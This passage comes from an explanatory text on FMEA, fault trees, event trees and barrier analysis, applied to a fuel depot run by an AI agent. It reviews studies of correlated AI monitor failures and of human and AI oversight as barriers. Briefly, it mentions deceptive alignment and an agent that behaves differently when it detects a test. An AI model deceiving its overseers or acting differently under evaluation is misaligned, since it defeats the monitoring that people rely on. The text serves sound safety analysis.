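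However, it only brings the wrong tank, a fatal failure, level with the spoiled diesel, a nuisance. The wrong tank's scores of 10, 2 and 2 give a Low priority, and so do the spoiled diesel's 4, 5 and 5. The handbook's method recommends that management review failures with a severity of 9 or 10 if their priority is High or Medium, so the wrong tank would not get that review. A fatal failure with an occurrence of 1 is Low even if nobody could detect it.

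That may be reasonable for a part with a long service record, but much less so for a learned component, where a 1 or a 2 for occurrence may only mean that the team hasn't seen the failure yet. The depot would do better to review every row with a severity of 9 or 10, whatever its priority, and to ask what evidence supports each low occurrence score. This would add work, which companies hope to avoid. Barsalou simulated 10,000 combinations of scores and found that acting on High and Medium priorities required as many actions as a threshold of 100 on the old number, while acting on High alone required fewer. But simulated scores may not resemble those in a real FMEA, so a company can't count on the same result.

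### From machine learning to agents

For *From plane crashes to algorithmic harm*, Rismani, Shelby and colleagues (2022) asked 30 people at six companies who worked on the social and ethical risks of machine learning whether FMEA could help them. The interviewers explained the method in about five minutes, using a car tyre as the example, then discussed it with them for about ten. Nobody carried out an FMEA, so the answers are first impressions.

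The practitioners liked the structure and could easily name failure modes, such as a chatbot that responds less favourably to people from poorer postcodes. They had more difficulty with the first column. They could list the functions of a product or the steps in its development, but not the functions of the model itself, because a large model has no separate parts that each do one job. They also doubted that anyone could score likelihood for a new technology, and asked how the method would work for a general-purpose model with no defined use. Several thought that their companies' incentives would be an obstacle, since product teams earn credit for launches. Rismani and colleagues' outline of FMEA reverses the detection scale, giving 10 to the failures that are easiest to detect. Anyone reviewing a finished FMEA should check for this error, because it gives hidden failures a lower priority.

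Analysts in medicine have since applied the method in full to a working AI system. The Radiation Planning Assistant, developed at the MD Anderson Cancer Center in Texas, outlines organs on a patient's scan and plans the radiotherapy. An earlier FMEA had found 290 possible failure modes, 126 of them unique to automation. In *Use of Large Language Models to Enhance Failure Mode and Effects Analysis*, Nair, Court and colleagues (2026) then used four language models to look for more. The models produced 190 candidates, and the team kept 79 after removing duplicates and vague or irrelevant suggestions. The highest score went to staff skipping a quality check because they assumed the software had already done it (8 × 5 × 9 = 360). The next two highest-scoring failures also involved people who each thought someone else was responsible.

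Two groups of users in South Africa found these risks plausible but said that local safeguards made several of them unlikely. Nobody has shown that the 79 additions prevent accidents. The study does show that language models are poor substitutes for experts at scoring, since the models' average priority number was 110 and the experts' was 36. The experts' scores are also only judgements, but with the study's threshold of 125, a difference that large could decide which failures get attention. *AI- and Ontology-Based Enhancements to FMEA for Advanced Systems Engineering* (2025) likewise lists inconsistent scoring as a limitation of language models.

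In *Monitoring Agentic Systems Before They're Reliable* (2026), Boston, Hanson and colleagues used severity levels adapted from the American military standard to sort monitors' findings about an AI agent that checks audit documents. Four of the five researchers work for a vendor, Reins AI. The monitors produced 10,453 findings in 220 runs on synthetic documents, and only the 243 rated critical were sent to a human. But 220 of those 243 came from a fault in the simulator, which counted hidden computer files as missing documents. The researchers had also planted errors in 100 of the runs, but the findings looked the same with and without them because the agent was reading every document as if it were an invoice. Sorting by severity reduced the findings a human had to read to about 2% of the total, but it couldn't make up for monitors that were checking the wrong things. The team left probability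 out of the sorting because a test on one synthetic system gave them no basis for estimating it.

The same gap is more serious for failures that nobody has recorded in service. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) gives a sample row for an AI system's alignment training. The failure mode is deceptive alignment, in which a system appears to share its developers' aims while pursuing others. The paper rates its severity as catastrophic, its occurrence as "low but non-zero" and the chance of detection as extremely low, and concludes that it deserves significant investment. On the car industry's scales, severity and detection would both be 10, and the action priority would be High if occurrence were 2 but Low if it were 1. There is no failure record to help choose between those two scores, so the row is a good reason to investigate deceptive alignment but a weak basis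 for ranking it.

### Failures that never get a row

Even an experienced team can leave out the most common failure. Shebl and colleagues compared the hospital FMEAs with three years of incident reports and found 22 relevant incidents. Nine were of kinds that neither team had listed, and seven of those nine were omitted doses, the type of failure staff reported most often. A team should therefore check its list against incident records before scoring.

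*A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI* (Li, Bickersteth and colleagues, 2025) sorts 499 publicly reported incidents into 14 failure modes, which are a starting point for an FMEA of a generative AI system. Most of the incidents arose from the way people used the system, including malicious use, and most harmed someone other than the user. An FMEA that lists only the model's errors would miss many of them. The incident counts cannot be used to set occurrence scores, because public reports are a skewed sample and rarely reveal which component failed.

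FMEA also considers failures one at a time. A frozen gauge and a dead high-level switch can each look tolerable in their own rows, and analysts need a method such as a fault tree to see what results when the two failures happen together.

A table of failure modes has no row for harm that occurs without a failed part, as at the English reactor. Pan and colleagues describe a maintenance assistant that retrieves an outdated procedure. The language model presents it as current, and a technician follows it. Something similar could happen at the depot if an operator, following the rules, drained a tank on higher ground into the tank that the agent is filling. The agent would stop the pump at the target level, as it should, but fuel would keep running downhill into the tank. When the fuel reached the high-level switch, the switch would work but couldn't stop the flow, because it only trips the pump,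 which would already be off.

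## Combining failures in a fault tree

Unlike an FMEA, a fault tree shows which combinations of failures could cause a particular unwanted event. The US nuclear regulator's Reactor Safety Study of 1975 was the first large-scale use of fault trees to estimate the probability of a catastrophe, according to *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026). Vesely, Goldberg and colleagues (1981) then wrote the regulator's manual, *Fault Tree Handbook*, which Stamatelatos, Vesely and colleagues (2002) updated for NASA as *Fault Tree Handbook with Aerospace Applications*. *PFL* (2023), a paper on a formal language for querying fault trees, reports that the American aviation and nuclear regulators require them.

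### Building the tree

The unwanted event at the head of the tree is called the top event. At the depot it could be "fuel overflows from a tank". The analyst writes its immediate causes below it, then the immediate causes of those, and so on down to basic events, which the tree doesn't break down further. A gate connects each event to its causes and shows whether all of them must occur together (an AND gate) or any one is enough (an OR gate).

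Stamatelatos and colleagues insist on taking one step at a time, which they call the "Think Small" rule. The immediate cause of the overflow is that fuel keeps entering a full tank, and the fuel could come from the pump or from another tank on higher ground. An analyst who skips that step and writes "the pump keeps running" directly under the overflow leaves the second source out of the tree.

The pump branch has an AND gate, because three things must go wrong during the same fill:

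- The agent misjudges the level and doesn't stop the pump in time.
- The operator doesn't notice and doesn't stop the pump by hand.
- The high-level trip fails. This event has an OR gate of its own, since either the switch sticks or its signal doesn't reach the pump.

The NASA handbook also has a "No Miracles" rule. If a component makes the situation worse by working normally, the analyst must assume that it works normally. In the depot's tree, the analyst can't assume that the pump will break down just when that would help.

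How far down a fault tree should go depends on the data. A valve has over a hundred parts, but there is little point in listing them if failure records exist only for the whole valve. Similarly, the depot's tree stops at "the agent misjudges the level" because nobody has failure rates for the parts of a neural network. The team can't build the tree just by combining rows from its FMEA, because the rows don't record which failures have to coincide. The FMEA is still useful for finding events that the tree has left out.

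A cut set is a combination of basic events sufficient to cause the top event. It is minimal if removing any one event leaves the rest insufficient. The pump branch has two minimal cut sets. In one, the agent misjudges the level, the operator misses the mistake and the switch sticks. In the other, the agent and the operator make the same mistakes, but the switch works and its signal gets lost. A minimal cut set with only one event is a single failure that can cause the accident, and it should get attention first.

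### From gates to numbers

If the events under an AND gate are independent, the analyst multiplies their probabilities:

P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B)

For an OR gate with independent events, the formula is:

P(A or B) = 1 − (1 − P(A)) × (1 − P(B))

When the probabilities are small, analysts add them. Suppose the depot's switch sticks 8 times in 1,000 and its signal gets lost 2 times in 1,000 (illustrative figures). The exact probability of at least one failure is 0.009984, and adding gives 0.01. Adding slightly overestimates the risk, which is cautious, but the approximation is only good for rare events. For two events that each have a probability of one half, it gives 1 instead of 0.75.

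The table applies these rules to the pump branch. All the figures are illustrative.

| | Screen shows the gauge reading | Screen shows the agent's own estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Fills a year | 500 | 500 |
| Agent misjudges the level | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| Operator misses it | 1 in 10 | 9 in 10 |
| Trip fails | 1 in 100 | 1 in 100 |
| Overfills a year | 0.0005 | 0.0045 |
| Average time between overfills | 2,000 years | about 220 years |

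In the first column, the chance of an overfill in any one fill is 0.001 × 0.1 × 0.01, or one in a million, which comes to 0.0005 a year at 500 fills a year. Summing the two minimal cut sets gives the same answer. The cut set with the stuck switch contributes four-fifths of the total, so money spent on the switch will reduce the risk more than money spent on its wiring.

In the second column, somebody has redesigned the screen so that it shows the agent's estimate of the level. Every component is as reliable as before, and the operator is just as alert. But when the agent is wrong the screen is wrong too, so the operator has almost nothing to notice, and overfills become nine times more frequent. The general rule for an AND gate covers this case:

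P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B, given that A has happened)

An analyst who tested the operator on ordinary days would measure a miss rate of 1 in 10 and use the wrong number.

### Failures with a shared cause

The redesigned screen creates a common-cause failure, in which several components or barriers fail from one shared cause. When analysts can name the cause, they give it its own place in the tree. A stuck gauge is one example, which the table leaves out because it counts only fills in which the gauge works. A stuck gauge misleads the agent and the operator at once, so it and a failed trip form a minimal cut set of two events, both of which occurred at Buncefield. With the figures in the table's first column, the agent and the operator are both wrong in 1 fill in 10,000. A gauge that stuck more often than once in 10,000 fills, which is about once in 20 years at this depot, would cause more overfills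 than the agent, and the Buncefield gauge stuck far more often than that.

Nobody can name every shared cause in advance. The beta-factor model combines the unnamed ones into a single number, beta, the fraction of a component's failures whose cause also makes an identical redundant component fail.

Suppose the depot adds two AI monitors to watch the agent, and each misses 1 dangerous fill in 100 (illustrative). If they are independent, both miss it in 0.01 × 0.01, or 1 in 10,000. If beta is 0.1, a tenth of each monitor's misses have a shared cause:

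- Both monitors miss for a shared reason: 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.001
- Both monitors miss for separate reasons: 0.009 × 0.009 = 0.000081
- Total: 0.001081, or about 1 in 900

So with a modest beta, the pair misses dangerous fills about eleven times as often as it would if the monitors failed independently. A third monitor with the same weakness would hardly help, because the chance of a shared failure stays at 1 in 1,000 however many monitors the depot buys. If failures were independent, three monitors would miss only one dangerous fill in a million.

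In *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?*, Ghanem and Al-Bander (2026) apply this model to AI systems that audit other AI systems. An auditor and the agent it audits may share a model family, training data, tools, safety filters or a hosting service, and each shared component could cause both to miss the same problem. Engineers estimate beta for machinery from a structured checklist, but there is no such tradition for AI. Ghanem and Al-Bander assumed their main value, 0.90 for an auditor from the same model family as the agent.

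Two monitors that share no components and do not affect each other would still not be independent, because some inputs are hard for any monitor. Suppose, for illustration, that 2% of dangerous fills are hard, perhaps because the fuel is foaming, and that each monitor misses half of the hard fills and none of the others. Each monitor then misses 1 in 100 dangerous fills overall, as before, but both miss the same quarter of the hard fills, which is 1 in 200 dangerous fills.

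### How often language models fail together

*Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj, 2026) provides the strongest measurement of how often copies of one model fail together. It reports a preregistered experiment by independent researchers with 18,000 trial missions, in which one agent handed its work to another and a fixed program scored both. When the two agents ran on the same small model, both failed in 90% of the missions where at least one did. The second agent may have inherited some of these failures from the first. But replacing the second agent's model with a different one weakened the link between their failures, which suggests that the shared model was part of the cause. A different model from another vendor weakened the link no more than one from the same vendor.

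Ghanem and Al-Bander give a formula for using such results in a tree. If two monitors each miss with probability p, and the correlation between their misses is ρ, then:

P(both miss) = p² + ρ × p × (1 − p)

Bhardwaj and colleagues measured a correlation of 0.916. If the depot's two monitors were that closely linked, they would both miss about 1 dangerous fill in 110, compared with 1 in 100 for one monitor alone, so the second would add almost no protection. Correlations vary with the task, so this result is a reason for caution about using copies of one model, not an estimate for a depot.

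Different models also make many of the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models. On one leaderboard of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with a third expected by chance. Agreement was higher between models from the same company, and also between accurate models from different companies. A model from Google and one from the company Writer agreed on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, though the researchers knew of no publicly stated connection between them. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) also found that models' mistakes grow more similar as the models become more capable. These findings count against the hope that better monitors will also be more independent.

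*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions. It cites earlier research that found correlations of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters. Some events surprise every forecaster, so the human range is a fairer baseline than zero, although it was measured on different questions.

In 1986 John Knight and Nancy Leveson had 27 programmers write the same program separately, and the programs failed together far more often than they would have if their failures had been independent. Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with AI coding agents in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*. They ran 48 programs on a million test inputs, and at least two programs failed on 429 of them, compared with about 115 expected under independence. Many of the joint failures came from hard or ambiguous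 passages in the specification.

Yet a majority vote among three of these programs cut the average number of failures from 387 to 131, and more than two-thirds of all possible trios never failed. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026), which covers twelve models and 224 programming problems, reports less encouraging results. Votes among three and five programs achieved only 43% and 44%, respectively, of the improvement that independent failures would have allowed, and less than 30% when all the programs came from one model. Redundancy therefore helps, but multiplying the programs' failure rates overstates its benefit.

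Some designers still assume that errors are independent. *The Six Sigma Agent* (2026), a design for reliable business software, takes a majority vote among several runs of a model and starts from this assumption because each run uses a different random seed and sampling settings. The paper also analyses what happens if the assumption is relaxed. A new seed can change an answer that the model was unsure of, but it can't supply knowledge that the model lacks or correct a wrong reading that every run receives. *The Illusion of Independent Quorums* (2026) simulated the problem of shared wrong information with three AI reviewers, any two of whom could approve an action. Without a shared fault, the reviewers wrongly approved fewer than 1.5% of unsafe tasks. With a shared fault, such as a false observation that reached all of them, they approved between 82% and 99.6%. The simulation didn't measure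 how often shared faults arise in practice, which an analyst also needs to know.

For the depot, a monitor that works on a different principle, such as the high-level switch, is more useful than another language model. But one careless technician who services both the gauge and the switch could leave both faulty.

### Where the agent's failure rate could come from

The depot's calculation used a failure rate of 1 in 1,000 for the agent. The agent has no service record, so that rate has to be tested in trials. If the agent failed once in 1,000 fills on average, the chance of 3,000 fills in a row without a failure would be 0.999 to the power of 3,000, or about 5%. So 3,000 trials without a failure support the claim, at 95% confidence, that the rate is below 1 in 1,000. In general, n trials without a failure support a rate below 3/n at the same confidence level. Statisticians call this the rule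 of three.

At 500 fills a year, the depot would need six years to collect that many. A single failure in that time would weaken the claim to about 1 in 630. The team will probably use a simulator instead, and the claim will then hold only if the simulated fills resemble real ones. They won't if, for instance, the agent can tell a test from a real fill and behaves differently.

The trials must also be independent. In *More Agents, More Reliable?*, Tunctürk, Papadopoulos and colleagues (2026) tested three language models that read official web pages about chemicals and listed the hazard statements on them. They ran each model ten times on each of nine chemicals, and 267 of the 270 calls were usable. But ten runs on the same page are not really ten separate pieces of evidence, and the researchers put the effective sample size between 9 and 267. Similarly, a depot that replayed 300 old transfers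 ten times each could not simply count them as 3,000 independent trials.

A failure rate holds only for a particular mix of work, which reliability engineers call the operational profile. Suppose, for illustration, that the agent fails in 1 of every 5,000 routine fills but 1 of every 100 fills that change tanks partway through. If 5% of fills include a change, it fails about 0.7 times in 1,000. If a new customer orders smaller batches and the share rises to 20%, the same agent fails about 2.2 times in 1,000, roughly three times the old rate.

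After a model update, the trial results no longer apply because the trials tested a different component. Users may not even know about the update. Tunctürk and colleagues used general names that didn't specify a dated version for two of their three models, so the vendors could have changed the models behind those names. The researchers recommend repeating the assessment whenever the model, the prompt or the mix of work changes, and not releasing the new version until it passes. For the depot, this would mean rerunning the 3,000 simulated fills before each update goes live and asking the AI company not to change the model without notice.

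### Learned components in published trees

*Towards Quality Management of Machine Learning Systems for Medical Applications* (2022) draws a fault tree for a medical process in which a learned model advises on treatment. The top event is the wrong treatment, and the branches lead back through the steps of the process, including the model's output. The tree complements an FMEA of the same process by showing connections between steps that tend to be hard to see in the FMEA. *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance* (2021) also pairs a fault tree with another method in its case study, using a HAZOP to find hazards and the fault tree to trace how a component's failure reaches the whole system.

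Tunctürk and colleagues go furthest with the numbers. They put a range on each model's failure probability instead of a single value, and pass the ranges through a network that has the same AND and OR logic as a fault tree. Their system took a majority vote among the three models, so it could fail if two models failed or if the vote itself did. This OR gate sets a limit, since no number of extra models can make the system more reliable than its voting rule. The results for a mix of work that they chose themselves were:

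| | Estimated probability of failure |
|---|---|
| Best model alone | 0.0005 to 0.036 |
| Middle model alone | 0.082 to 0.126 |
| Worst model alone | 0.339 to 0.377 |
| Majority vote of all three | 0.036 to 0.062 |

The vote protected against the worst model but did no better than the best one. If the voting step failed 5% of the time, the vote would also lose most of its advantage over the middle model. The test covered only nine chemicals, so these figures demonstrate the method but are weak evidence about the models. The vote's one failure is probably the most useful finding. A server error had disabled one model, so the remaining two had to agree, and one of them left out a hazard. The researchers had not included this fallback in their network.

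Jackson and colleagues, who drew on a workshop with 22 experts, doubt that the classical approach suits advanced AI without major changes. It assumes that analysts can list in advance the ways a system fails. But a language model in an open-ended setting can fail in ways that hide the error, and nobody can follow its reasoning from the outside. They describe one adaptation that gives broad bands of risk with written assumptions instead of exact probabilities. Their main concern is catastrophic misuse and loss of control, which could happen in very many ways. Their objection is weaker for a depot with one top event and three barriers, although the agent's failure rate is just as hard to defend there.

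A tree is useful even when that rate is unknown. Stamatelatos and colleagues note that it is "not in itself a quantitative model", and the depot's tree shows the danger of a stuck gauge before anyone has estimated a probability. Comparisons can also hold when the rate is unknown. If the agent failed once in 100 fills instead of once in 1,000, the figures in both columns of the depot's table would be ten times higher, but the redesigned screen would still make overfills nine times more frequent. The managers can therefore reject the new screen without settling how often the agent fails.

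They can also run the calculation backward. Suppose they keep the new screen and will accept at most 0.001 overfills a year (an illustrative figure; a later section covers how to set such a limit). The agent may then fail no more than once in 4,500 fills, and by the rule of three they would need 13,500 failure-free trials to support that. If they can't get that many, they have to change the screen or improve the trip.

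Giving up on numbers altogether also has drawbacks. Early in the Apollo programme, NASA had someone calculate the chance of sending astronauts to the moon and bringing them back. The answer was so low that NASA turned away from this kind of analysis and relied on FMEA and other qualitative methods until after the *Challenger* accident in 1986.

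## Following a hazard to its consequences and testing the barriers

The depot's fault tree stops when fuel starts to spill. Analysts use an event tree to work out whether the spill then causes an explosion, pollutes the groundwater or stays inside the bund. An event tree starts from one event and branches forward, usually according to whether each barrier works. Multiplying the probabilities along a branch gives the probability of the outcome at its end.

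The method requires analysts to consider that any barrier can fail. According to the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's 1975 *Reactor Safety Study*, conventional analyses specified enough redundancy to keep a reactor's safety features working at some minimum level and didn't consider their total failure further. The study instead treated every failure as possible and gave each a probability.

### An event tree for the depot

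The fault tree gave an illustrative 0.0005 overfills a year, or 500 in a million years of operation. No depot lasts that long, but the larger unit makes small probabilities easier to compare. Suppose the depot also has gas detectors that stop the pump when they sense petrol vapour. The tree uses these illustrative figures:

- The gas detectors stop the pump early in 9 overfills out of 10. An early stop leaves too little vapour to explode.
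- After a late stop, the vapour ignites 1 time in 10 and explodes.
- If there is no fire, the bund leaks 1 time in 20 and fuel reaches the groundwater.

| Pump stops | Vapour ignites | Bund | Outcome | Times in a million years (illustrative) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | No | Holds | Contained spill | 427.5 |
| Early | No | Leaks | Polluted groundwater | 22.5 |
| Late | No | Holds | Contained spill | 42.75 |
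| Late | No | Leaks | Polluted groundwater | 2.25 |
| Late | Yes | Not considered | Explosion | 5 |

The depot can therefore expect 5 explosions and about 25 groundwater spills in a million years. Perfect gas detectors would prevent every explosion in this tree, but about 25 groundwater spills would remain because nearly all of them follow an early stop. To protect the aquifer, the depot has to repair the bund or prevent the overfills.

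The redesigned screen, which shows the agent's estimate instead of the gauge reading, makes overfills nine times more frequent. With the gas detectors and the bund unchanged, every outcome in the tree also becomes nine times more frequent, which means 45 explosions and about 223 groundwater spills. The increase could be larger if the gas detectors only sounded an alarm and left the operator to stop the pump, because an operator whose screen shows a half-empty tank may well dismiss the alarm as false.

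The least certain figure is the chance of ignition. According to the Process Safety Leadership Group's *Safety and environmental standards for fuel storage sites* (2009), guidance written for British depots after Buncefield, some companies used a probability of 0.3, which came from offshore blowouts and doesn't apply directly to an overflowing tank. The chance also rises toward certainty as the cloud grows and persists. At 0.3 the depot would have 15 explosions in a million years, and if ignition were certain it would have 50. An analyst should report that range, because 5 alone looks far more exact than it is.

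The depot's tree also leaves out pollution after a fire, although firefighting foam reached the aquifer at Buncefield. The Leadership Group's longer event tree for environmental harm adds branches for whether firefighters apply water, whether liquid escapes the bund and then the rest of the site, and whether off-site measures fail. Even if every explosion at the depot polluted the groundwater, the total would rise only from 25 to 30, but the extra five would probably be the worst. That is a reason to list outcomes separately instead of adding them up.

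### The bow-tie diagram

A bow-tie diagram combines a fault tree and an event tree. The unwanted event is in the middle, with its causes on the left and its consequences on the right, and the analyst draws the barriers across the lines connecting them. Ringstad, Fernandes and Ludvigsen (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Major Accident Risk*, describe the bow-tie diagram as a common tool in the oil and gas industry. All three work on safety at the Norwegian oil company Equinor.

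Bow-tie diagrams make a missing barrier easy to see. At the depot, the line from "agent misjudges the level" to "fuel overflows" crosses two barriers, the operator and the high-level trip. The line from "fuel runs downhill from a higher tank" crosses only the operator, because the trip works by stopping the pump, which is already off in this case.

The analyst has to decide which event goes in the middle of the bow-tie. Markussen, van der Meulen and colleagues (2024) put it earlier in the sequence, at the point where an AI system has delivered data or a command that makes the operation unsafe. Their bow-tie covers AI systems in general and comes from *“State of the art” for responsible use of artificial intelligence*, a report by the assurance company DNV for Norway's offshore safety authority, Havtil. The causes include poor training data, changed operating conditions, hardware faults and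 sabotage. The barriers on the left, before the event, are testing the model, checking its input data and comparing its results with those of a different tool. The barriers on the right, after it, are manual override, a separate control system, an automatic shutdown, and keeping people out of the danger area.

The first three barriers on the right depend on something detecting the unsafe condition in time and independently of the AI system. Markussen and colleagues expect this to be the main difficulty in many uses of AI. An AI system may raise no alarm in a situation its training didn't cover, and then nobody has a reason to press the override button.

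A bow-tie diagram can also make a system look better protected than it is, because it doesn't show whether six barriers on the same line share a power supply, a sensor or a technician.

### Three tests for a barrier

Layer of protection analysis (LOPA) sets rules for deciding what counts as a barrier. It follows one path at a time, from a single cause to a single consequence:

Frequency of harm = frequency of the cause × probability that each barrier fails × probability of any other condition the harm requires

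At the depot, the agent misjudges the level in 1 of every 1,000 fills, or 0.5 times a year. The probability of failure is 0.1 for the operator, 0.01 for the trip and 0.1 for the gas detectors, and the probability of ignition is 0.1. Multiplying the yearly rate by these probabilities gives 0.000005 explosions a year, the same as in the event tree. All these figures are illustrative. An analyst can lower the result simply by adding barriers to the formula, so the Leadership Group requires each barrier to pass three tests.

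To be effective, a barrier must detect the danger, determine what to do, and do it in time. A gas detector that only rings a bell is just part of a barrier. So is an evacuation plan, which is useless until somebody knows that a tank is overflowing. A barrier may also be effective against one harm but not another. A bund can keep petrol out of the groundwater, but it can't stop a vapour cloud from forming, so it doesn't count as a barrier against an explosion.

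**A barrier must be independent** of the cause and of every other barrier. Suppose the gas detectors stop the pump through the same wiring as the high-level switch. In 100 of the 500 overfills, the trip failed because its signal didn't reach the pump, so the gas detectors' signal won't reach it either. The detectors also fail in 40 of the other 400 overfills. That makes 140 late stops and 14 explosions in a million years, compared with 5 explosions before. All these figures are illustrative. Separate wiring to a separate valve would avoid this shared failure.

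The barrier must be **auditable**, meaning the depot can show that it still works. A switch needs regular tests under realistic conditions to show this. The high-level switch at Buncefield was independent of the gauge and might have been effective, but a missing padlock had disabled it.

Even a barrier that passes gets limited credit. If a trip doesn't meet IEC 61511, the international standard for safety instruments in the process industries, analysts may assume that it stops at most 9 dangerous fills out of 10. The depot can therefore use its figure of 99 in 100 only if the trip meets the standard. For a control system outside the standard, analysts must assume at least one dangerous failure per 100,000 hours, or about one every 11 years, even if its record looks better. If an AI company claimed that its agent had one dangerous failure a century, analysts at the depot could not use that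 figure.

Companies often apply these rules badly. *A review of Layers of Protection Analysis (LOPA) analyses of overfill* (Chambers, Wilday and Turner, 2009) examined in detail seven of 15 analyses from British sites. Most used some data that were inappropriate or very uncertain. Some split a cause into several parts and treated the parts as independent, even though one tired operator could make several errors during the same fill. Only one tested how much its result depended on an assumption, and it varied a single figure.

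Chambers and colleagues judged the documents without knowing the sites, so some of their criticisms may be unfair. They also note that the consultants who wrote most of the analyses generally recommended highly reliable overfill protection. That was sensible, because little could be concluded from the numbers.

### Can a human overseer count as a barrier?

Many plans for AI systems rely on a person to catch the machine's mistakes. Ringstad and colleagues object that such plans assume human oversight is possible and feasible. LOPA requires the analyst to justify that assumption. The safety driver in the 2018 Uber crash, discussed in a later section, had this kind of job.

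The overseer must be able to see something that the AI system can't. The Leadership Group suggests asking why a checker would spot an error that the person doing the task missed. A checker who uses the same faulty information will probably make the same mistake, and then the check is worthless. So the depot's operator doesn't count as a barrier against a stuck gauge, or against the agent's own misjudgement if the screen shows only the agent's estimate.

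There must also be enough time. An operator who responds to an alarm has to observe it, diagnose the problem, plan a response and carry it out. In the Leadership Group's worked examples, one site allows five minutes for this. Another, which has no automatic trip, allows ten minutes on the basis of timed exercises. Suppose one metre of height in the depot's tank holds 500,000 litres. At 10,000 litres a minute the level rises 2 centimetres a minute, so a ten-minute response requires an alarm at least 20 centimetres below the point of overflow. If the pipeline company raises the flow by half, as it did at Buncefield and more, those ten minutes shrink to six minutes and 40 seconds. (The depot's figures are illustrative.)

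The time allowed for an operator to respond starts with an alarm, and a mistaken agent may not raise one. Suppose, with illustrative figures, that the agent should stop the pump when the level is 40 centimetres below the point of overflow but doesn't, and the tank will overflow 20 minutes later. An operator who checks the screen every 15 minutes may have only 5 minutes left when they first have a chance to notice, and they need 10 to respond.

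Noticing is also difficult for psychological reasons. According to research summarised by Markussen and colleagues, people who supervise automation assume that everything is fine (complacency) or that the system is probably right (automation bias), and they become less alert. When the automation fails, they have to work out the state of the process while trying to regain control of it. Language models may add to the problem because their plans sound convincing. People who have used them for low-risk office work may also trust them just as readily in high-risk work.

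The depot's operators would have little reason to stay suspicious. The agent makes one dangerous misjudgement every two years, so with four operators sharing the shifts, each would be on duty for one about every eight years. A more reliable agent would make their job harder. If its failure rate dropped tenfold, from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000, while the operators' miss rate rose from 1 in 10 to 5 in 10, overfills would fall only by half. These figures are illustrative. Markussen and colleagues describe the tendencies but give no miss rates, so their report can't be used to set a figure for the depot.

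Because of this uncertainty, the standards let an analysis assume that a barrier a person must activate reduces the risk by at most a factor of ten. The depot's fault tree, in which the operator misses 1 mistake in 10, uses the best figure allowed. But this limit is a convention, and a particular operator may do much worse.

The depot can estimate how often operators miss a fault by running unannounced drills in a simulator that looks like the real control room. By the rule of three, 30 drills without a miss would support a miss rate below 1 in 10 at 95% confidence. With one miss, the depot would need 46 drills to support the same claim. The drills should be rare, because operators who expect a planted fault every day will watch more closely than they would in normal service.

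Training should concentrate on the tanks and pumps. Markussen and colleagues argue that deep knowledge of the process is usually far more valuable than knowledge of how the AI works. An operator who knows that the tank level should rise 20 centimetres in ten minutes can recognise a stuck gauge without understanding neural networks.

A human overseer can count as one barrier that reduces risk by at most a factor of ten if the person has independent information, enough time and a separate way to stop the process, and if drills show that people notice problems. A person who only approves the agent's plans meets none of these conditions.

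### Can an AI monitor count as a barrier?

A second AI system that watches the agent has to pass the same tests. If it reads the same gauge as the agent, it doesn't count as a barrier against that gauge sticking. Sharing a computer is also a problem, since Markussen and colleagues don't accept even a manual override as independent if its software runs on the same hardware as the AI.

A monitor with its own flow meter would be much more useful, because it could calculate how much fuel has entered the tank and compare the result with the gauge. But an ordinary program can do this simple arithmetic. Safety functions in the petroleum industry have fairly simple logic, which is why Markussen and colleagues think the extra complexity of AI is hard to justify there.

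If the monitor only alerts the operator, the two form one barrier. Suppose the monitor notices 9 dangerous fills out of 10 and the operator, who relies on its alerts, responds correctly to 9 alerts out of 10. Together they stop 81 dangerous fills in 100 and miss 19. An analyst who counted them as two barriers would multiply 0.1 by 0.1 and conclude that they miss only 1 in 100. The operator may also watch the gauge less carefully once the monitor is there. The Leadership Group warns of this effect with human checkers, saying that people may take less care when they know somebody will check their work.

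Auditing an AI monitor is harder than testing a switch. Some AI systems give different results when the same test is repeated, so one successful test is weak evidence that the monitor works reliably. Updates to the monitor also make old test results obsolete, as updates to the agent do. DNV (2026) therefore recommends real-time monitoring and regular updates to the evidence. The company sells assurance and would benefit if its clients followed this advice.

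An AI monitor outside the safety standard can therefore receive at most the same credit as a human operator, and only if it can stop the pump itself. The depot could still benefit from adding one. Markussen and colleagues suggest that AI, in addition to people, might eventually activate safety functions that only people activate today. A monitor allowed to stop the pump but not start it would add little new danger. However, its false alarms would cost money, and managers who pay the delay charges might be tempted to switch it off.

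### Barrier management in the Norwegian petroleum sector

Norway's petroleum industry already has a system for keeping barriers in working order. Havtil's regulations require that no single failure or mistake lead to unacceptable consequences. Companies must identify threats, define barriers against them, test and maintain those barriers, and monitor their condition for as long as the installation operates. The regulations mostly state the result a company must achieve and let the company decide how. When Markussen and colleagues wrote their report in 2024, the industry had no standards or guidelines of its own for the safe use of AI.

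This approach makes it easier to use AI for control than for protection. The regulations apply the strict software requirements to the barriers, because control systems are expected to fail sometimes. That works well if a simple measurement can identify the danger, as it can with the depot's high-level switch.

Stopping the system works less well as a safeguard when stopping is itself dangerous. A floating drilling rig needs its positioning system to keep working, so it needs a second, independent control system in case the first fails, and often a person has to decide when to switch. Markussen and colleagues see the industry moving into a "grey area" in which such complex functions have to work continuously. Aviation and the railways handle this by building the control system to a very high standard, but few people in Norway have experience with this. They recommend that the industry explore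 automatic ways to detect unsafe conditions instead of relying more heavily on operators.

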